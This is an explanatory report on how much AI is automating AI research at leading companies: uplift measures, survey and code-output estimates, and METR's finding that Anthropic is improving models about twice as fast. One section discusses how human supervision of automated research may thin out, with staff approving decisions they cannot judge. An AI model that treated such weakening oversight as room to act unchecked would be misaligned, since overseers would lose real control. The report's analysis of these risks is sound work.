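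The forecasters had anticipated the objection, arguing that if AI chose much better experiments, progress could more than double even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it measures the time needed for a fixed piece of work and ignores improvements in the work's quality. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late. The forecasters also explained that their "superhuman AI researcher" could do everything that researchers and engineers now do to improve AI. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misread the term, though he still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe. He and the forecasters still disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

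### Faster researchers and more researchers

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring uplift as *serial labour acceleration*. AI gives a company a serial labour acceleration of N if the company would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having everyone work N times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

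*Parallel labour acceleration* replaces the faster staff with N times as many people of similar skill and knowledge. This is worth much less, because new staff duplicate some of each other's work and many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

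In Jones's model of discovery, if the exponent λ on the number of researchers is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. Leaving compute aside, a company would need 16 times as many researchers to match the effect of making each one four times faster.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* helps readers judge the value of speed by comparing a normal AI company with an imaginary "SlowCorp", which has about a week for every year the normal company has, a fifth of the staff and no researchers of above-median ability. The further someone expects SlowCorp to fall behind, the more they should expect a company to gain if AI gave it the same advantages over today's companies. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would nearly keep up, perhaps because compute matters more than labour, should therefore expect little from automation.

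AI can supply both serial and parallel labour, since a model can work faster than a person and a company can run many copies. A count of agents measures only parallel labour, so 10,000 agents contribute much less than a workforce sped up 10,000-fold, even if each agent is as good as a researcher.

Serial labour acceleration also differs from the speedup in overall AI progress. In Redwood Research's rough formula, the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so quadrupling everyone's speed with the same compute makes this research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which this calculation assumes AI labour doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling it would take a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3. Redwood considers labour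 exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range, quadrupling everyone's speed makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

### When the work itself changes

AI's share of research work depends on which tasks are counted, and cheap AI labour changes which tasks people choose to do. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand, until compilers, which translate more readable code into those instructions, took over nearly all of that work. By the standards of the early 1950s, computers now do almost all programming. This did not lead to a takeoff. Programmers spent their time analysing problems and designing programs instead, as Vivek Haldar recounts on his website, and companies hired many more of them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's AI tools in the same way.

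The objection is that AI's share of the work means little if the work keeps changing. As AI's share of the old tasks approaches 100%, people may still be doing nearly all of the new tasks that limit progress.

METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) shows how much the choice of list can matter. An engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. There are three ways to calculate the uplift:

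- *On the old tasks.* The original eight hours of work would now take six, an uplift of 33%.
- *On the new tasks.* The present day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.
- *In value.* This compares what the work is worth before and after. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the uplift is 41%.

The uplift in value lies between the other two as long as people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The three figures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks a lot. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the other two figures are 67% and 200%, and the uplift in value is 124%.

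The estimated speedup also depends on when someone measures the time people spend on the tasks that AI accelerates, an issue that *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) raises. Suppose AI makes some tasks ten times faster. If those tasks took half of the working day before AI, Amdahl's law gives a 1.8-fold speedup on the old mix of tasks. If they take half of the day now, the same day's work would have taken 5.5 days without AI. Both figures could describe the same company, and neither necessarily matches the gain in value.

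In the extreme case, AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would have bothered to do before. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had never thought one worth months of work. The time saved on such a task is almost no guide to the task's value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) therefore treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a loose upper limit on the true gain.

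The best answer to the objection is to measure uplift in total research output. Serial labour acceleration does this by comparing the progress a company makes with AI to the progress it would make without AI if its people worked faster, with people free to choose their tasks in both cases. A Redwood Research reader correctly objected that faster people would still write less code than people with AI do now, and would do more of other things, but the comparison is still valid if the company judges both arrangements by their results.

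Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift in value has one clear meaning if doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value. Otherwise, it can depend on whether we measure how much sooner people could have reached the old level of output with AI, or how much longer they would have needed to reach the new level without it. The second figure could be enormous if some results were practically impossible without AI.

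Compilers show that a large uplift can occur without a takeoff. Programmers without compilers would have to work many times faster to produce today's software. But compilers never took over analysis and design, and later compilers added much less uplift than the first. The sign to look for is uplift that keeps rising with each new generation of models, including on the tasks people moved on to after AI took over their old ones.

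### Which tasks may stay human longest

A list of tasks is still useful for finding the ones that delay the rest. The standard American database of occupations is too coarse for this. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks across the six phases of research described earlier. The "running" phase, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping released models available to users.

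Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, AI does most of it from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It took the most care in splitting decisions that need judgement, such as whether to try a new training method at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI could make them.

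The ratings are the researchers' own impressions, and the list has no weights, so it can't be turned directly into a share of the work. A company could supply the weights by recording how its researchers spend their time, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The paper also suggests tracking how much of a company's research spending goes on compute. That figure would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if the company ran more experiments.

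A list of tasks can also leave things out. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman argues that people use some high-level skills throughout the working day, and that these never appear as separate items. Epoch AI notes the opposite problem, that a list can include human tasks that might become unnecessary. AI systems doing research may not need to write memos for one another, for example, and might make progress by methods that look nothing like present research.

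Many people expect "research taste" to stay human longest. This is the judgement behind open-ended decisions, such as which experiment to run or when to give up on an idea. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected AI to automate engineering sooner than coming up with ideas.

The evidence since then is mixed. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. In the Anthropic comparison described earlier, Claude chose better next steps than researchers more than half the time. However, models did badly in *TASTE* (2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton asked them to pick, from two AI safety research proposals, the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60%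 of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Other researchers picked it 77% of the time.

That gap is hard to interpret because the test has only 92 pairs of proposals and measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Before the experts discussed the proposals and the clear cases were selected, their agreement was only 53%, close to chance. Some of the models' errors came from favouring proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this.

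The results are consistent with each other if AI has better research taste where experiments soon show which judgments were right. Much of the research that makes models more capable is like this, because researchers can test improvements on benchmarks. Safety research often concerns future systems and lacks such a test. AI's poor taste in safety research is therefore weak evidence that the need for human taste would hold back a takeoff. That need is more likely to hold back a takeoff when it comes to choosing long-term research directions, because it can take years to learn whether a direction was good.

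Companies can also make up for poor taste by running more experiments. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman describes a fast scenario in which human creativity is still a bottleneck, but AI runs so many experiments that some lead to lucky discoveries. This works only with enough compute. When chips are scarce, each bad experiment takes the place of a better one, and taste becomes more valuable.

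### Whether people could keep a small supervisory role

People could supervise AI research without doing much of it, but whether this slows progress depends on how often the work has to wait for them. Suppose each round of research takes 30 days, followed by one day in which people decide whether to continue. If AI does the research ten times faster, a round takes four days instead of 31, which is nearly eight times faster. If AI does it 100 times faster, a round takes 1.3 days, which is about 24 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, each round still includes the day of review, so the reviews would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after rounds had become about 31 times faster.

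Checking every result is more restrictive, because the checking grows with the output. If people need ten hours to review research that used to take 100 hours, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Anthropic has already found that human review becomes a bottleneck when AI writes code faster than people can read it. To avoid this, a company can have people check a sample and leave the rest to AI, or let work continue while the checks are under way. Either way, people inspect a shrinking share of the research.

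Chan, Padarath and colleagues say supervision could become easier because AI systems leave detailed records and other AI systems can monitor them all the time. But it could become harder because AI can produce more work than people can review, make errors that are hard to spot and use methods that people don't understand. Staff who no longer do the research themselves may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

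Cotra's milestones measure how much people still contribute to research, even as supervisors, by how much progress would slow if they left. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make any progress at all without people, and "parity" when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse. Cotra counts research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its research speed. By that test, a company could have fully automated its research and still employ hundreds of supervisors.

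The test measures how much people add to the pace of research, not whether they understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the measures proposed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues tests whether staff still understand the work. In a takeoff, people could approve every major decision, and so appear to be in charge, without being able to tell a good decision from a bad one.

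## How much of the work AI does at the leading companies

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. That figure counts only lines that go into production, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The 80% figure is conservative because the company can't trace every line to its author, and because programs generated some of the remaining lines automatically. People at Anthropic now write very little code by hand.

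Anthropic's research depends on much more than code. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company reported that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This is consistent with Claude writing nearly all of the company's code, since Claude can write the code for a project that a person leads.

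The extra code doesn't seem to be worse. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though some disagreed. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of the claude.ai website.

Some of the AI-written code does work that people would never have got round to. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But as with other "Cadillac tasks", the time saved is a poor measure of the value, because no one would have spent that time on them.

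### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Agents now account for about three-quarters of the combined hours, but this does not measure their share of the work, because an agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a researcher's.

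The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs, and "researcher" includes people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 of AI a day by November. Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) estimates the recent growth rate.

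Much of the growth came suddenly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to use than its predecessors, part of the rise reflects higher prices rather than more work. The same caution applies to the hundredfold growth in research compute for internal coding that OpenAI reported in July.

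OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. This measure understates planning because a decision about what to study next may take a paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

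Agents seem to have replaced some human work instead of just adding to it. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help on one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those requests went instead.

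It is harder to tell how much agents have increased the number of experiments. OpenAI's average experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute also grew a lot over that time.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in November, when OpenAI published a second report on its research.

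Anthropic reports a higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because each sorts its own tasks and uses its own AI to judge success. The success rate also depends on which tasks staff choose to give agents. It understates the improvement if staff assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates what agents can do if staff don't assign the tasks they expect agents to fail.

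### Where agents succeed and where they fail

Tests that give every model the same task avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

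Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is more informative, because it shows very rapid progress at improving a program when the goal is fixed and every attempt gets a score.

Anthropic has also tried agents on a whole research project, on whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

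The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked ordinary weeks. The project is good evidence that agents can search for a solution to a well-posed problem, and that a company can buy a lot of this searching cheaply.

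Other tests show similar progress. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI, which made the test, estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

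All of these tests have a right answer or a score to aim for. Agents do less well on some of the work inside companies. At OpenAI in November 2026, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, according to Udinmwen. AI can therefore write most of a company's code and still fail at most of the complex coding for inference. This matters for a takeoff because the second feedback loop described earlier depends on AI making inference cheaper.

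Anthropic's choice of cases weakens the evidence on AI's judgement. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to go off course. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

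Claude's success rate on an ordinary sample of decisions would depend on how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic doesn't report. The judge was another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out but not what would have happened if the researcher had followed Claude's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% within about five months suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers in general.

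### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median answer in February was two times as much with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

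Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the software around the model. None of them had thought this possible with Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion with the respondents.

A model could quadruple people's output without being able to replace any of them, if it did the slow parts of everyone's job. But there are good reasons to think the fourfold estimate is too high. Anthropic believes the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. Todd adds that the people who use AI most were overrepresented in the survey. Respondents also had to imagine doing their present jobs without a tool they use all day.

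People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as METR found in a trial in early 2025. For each task that experienced open-source developers already planned to do, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also thinks the developers misjudged their speed partly because they were inexperienced with AI, which Anthropic's staff are not. The trial is still evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true uplift would be a little under three. There is no particular reason to expect the same error,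 but the example shows that their uplift could still be large even if they had seriously misjudged it.

METR has not been able to settle the question with another trial because, according to Kwa, developers had become too attached to AI for an experiment in which some of them had to work without it. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an uplift of about two. The developers' reluctance is good evidence that they find AI valuable, but the figure of two is another self-report. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

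### What eight times as much code implies

Another way to estimate uplift is to start from output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a note for METR in July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

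Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before they had AI. In his simplest model, research output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

This model assumes a particular relation between code and other work, but the two could instead be strong complements or close substitutes. They would be substitutes if, for example, researchers could try every idea rather than thinking about which to try. The eightfold rise fits either case, because the amount of code depends on both how fast people produce it and how long they spend on it.

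| Relation between code and other work | Code produced per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding (50% before AI) | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between (the simplest model) | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| Close substitutes | 4.2 times as much | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first case, AI makes coding 23 times faster, but researchers soon have all the code they can use. They cut their coding time to a third, so they produce only eight times as much code. They spend the saved time on the other work that now limits their progress, and do about two-thirds more of it.

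In the last case, AI makes coding only about four times faster. But because more code is a good substitute for other work, researchers now code almost all day, and with the extra time coding they produce eight times as much code.

The uplift is almost the same in all three cases, partly by luck. The estimates agree this closely only when the amount of code rises by a factor of about seven or eight. That rise also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because people would have only twice as much time for the other work.

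The three cases differ greatly, however, in how much further gains in coding speed would help. If code and other work are strong complements, Kwa's formula implies that AI doubling coding speed again would raise the uplift from 2.75 to only about 3.0, and the uplift could never exceed 4 however fast coding became. If they are close substitutes, the uplift would roughly double, to about 6. A takeoff driven by better coding agents is therefore much more plausible if they are close substitutes. Anthropic could learn which case is closer to the truth by measuring how much of their time its researchers now spend coding. Kwa considers 17% about the lowest plausible share.

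Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the figures people told him were reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. In the simplest model, an eightfold rise in code means an uplift of 1.9 if the true share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes would be serious, so Kwa also tried a version that separates the two. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between them, the eightfold rise could mean that AI made routine code 23 times faster and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. The uplift would then be about 2.5. Other plausible splits of coding time give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

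AI may also use more lines than people do for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and the uplift falls to about two. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when the company's output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and he doesn't think later models are much wordier.

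Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Researchers may also code more than is good for their research because coding with AI is fun. Both would lower the true uplift. On the other hand, all of these estimates assume that AI helps only with coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

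Kwa's overall estimate for Anthropic is an uplift of about 2.5.

### Whether the uplift could really be four

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the uplift from Mythos Preview was much smaller, at about 1.55, or about 1.75 for engineering alone. He stresses that this is a rough guess. He also thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

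The table shows what each estimate would mean for the overall speed of AI progress, using Redwood's formula from the previous section.

| Estimate of uplift at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 (median of Anthropic's survey) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |

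If the uplift were really four, a year's worth of progress would take about seven months. A speedup that large should show in the models that companies release, so the pace of progress is a check on the survey. The check takes time, however, because the staff were describing how Mythos Preview affected their work in March 2026, and most of that work would go into later models. Todd makes the same point about Mythos Preview itself, which was a big step forward even though the models that helped build it had provided too little uplift to explain the jump.

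If Greenblatt came to believe in a fourfold uplift, his median estimate of the time until AI can take over coding would fall from four years to 1.3. His estimate for AI that contributes as much to AI research as people do would fall from five years to 2.5. Most of the change would come from concluding that today's models are already much closer to those abilities than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

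Anthropic draws a different conclusion from its survey. When it announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research finds that requirement very hard to believe. Greenblatt's formula puts it at about 5.3, and he understands that another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, would put it at about eight.

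The disagreement is about how much research depends on labour. For an uplift of 40 to only double the speed of progress, the exponent on labour in Redwood's formula would have to be about 0.25, just below the range Redwood considers plausible. A fourfold uplift would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic may therefore be right both that its staff are several times more productive and that progress hasn't sped up much. But in that case, AI's share of the work would be a poor indicator of a takeoff, because even a very large increase in research labour would do little without more compute. Greenblatt suspects a simpler explanation, that the survey mostly captured people's general impressions rather than any particular kind of uplift.

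### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published since then fit the middle of this path.

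Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the important ones. A model that has learned what typical research looks like might be especially bad at recognising the exceptions.

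Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the progress firsthand, and some said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, so the results are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

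The researchers also named limits other than people's time. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. One company researcher thought data might determine how far self-improvement could go.

Another company researcher said that a model would have to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before human time stopped limiting progress. Agents can now do this when a program supplies a score, but they are less reliable at choosing what to investigate next.

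## Whether AI's work is making AI progress faster

AI could do a growing share of a company's research without the company's models improving any faster, if the extra experiments yielded little or had to wait for chips. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of improvement at Anthropic directly and work out how much AI had changed it. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

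### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

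The assessment compares the year after October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR put the new pace at about twice the old one, but said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

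The scores include models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each of these by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The date matters because a company can use a model in its research for months before customers see it. METR relied on Anthropic's records and did not try the models itself.

### How to measure a bend in a trend

To estimate a change of pace, researchers plot each model's score against its date. They fit one straight line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

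The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. Anthropic made its own estimates in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose more than fourfold. Very few models came after that date, so Mythos Preview's high score largely determined the slope after the break.

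METR had more models to work with, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% on a test is a large gain in ability if the questions missed at first are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the spread of difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

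The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor guide to its progress. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

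### Mythos as a one-off jump

A single unusually good model can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra eight. It gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times its normal pace. Over two years it gains 38, about 1.3 times the normal pace. The apparent speed-up shrinks as time passes, while a real change in the trend would persist.

Mythos Preview might have been a jump of this kind, but the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress was otherwise no faster. Adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, when the effect of a single jump should have begun to fade. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

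Progress could also have jumped at Mythos and then continued at a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the scores quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give staff time to put Mythos to use, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

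By dprkay's estimate, the smaller Opus models have been gaining almost 35 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models. That can't continue for long, because Opus would overtake Mythos. The faster gains could be a temporary catch-up if Anthropic now trains Opus on material that Mythos produces.

A jump at Mythos would also weaken the case that AI caused the speed-up, because in April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The best evidence for AI's contribution is therefore the faster progress after Mythos.

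### Training compute, hiring, experiments or AI

METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a company's training compute grows fourfold every year, the extra compute adds about the same number of points to the index each year, and the trend stays straight. Compute would make the trend steeper only if it started growing faster.

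Causes other than AI remain possible, and METR thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Little of the basis for this guess is public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

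The redacted evidence is also inconclusive. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." The 80% figure is best read as the judgement of people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

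It may also give AI credit for extra experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR's point about training compute doesn't rule this out.

Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose algorithmic research became 2.5 times as fast because labour and experiment compute both rose to 2.5 times their old trend. The extra labour alone would have made it 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, times as fast, an increase of 0.66 out of 1.5, or 44%. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI's share falls below half.

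This argument is based on incentives, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to test it. If it is right, AI still prompted the extra spending, but the acceleration depended on a growing supply of chips, and a takeoff has to continue even if that supply stops growing.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a factor of about ten. Cotra (2026) derives this estimate in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

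The first step is from overall progress to algorithms. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress:

speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / share of progress that came from algorithms

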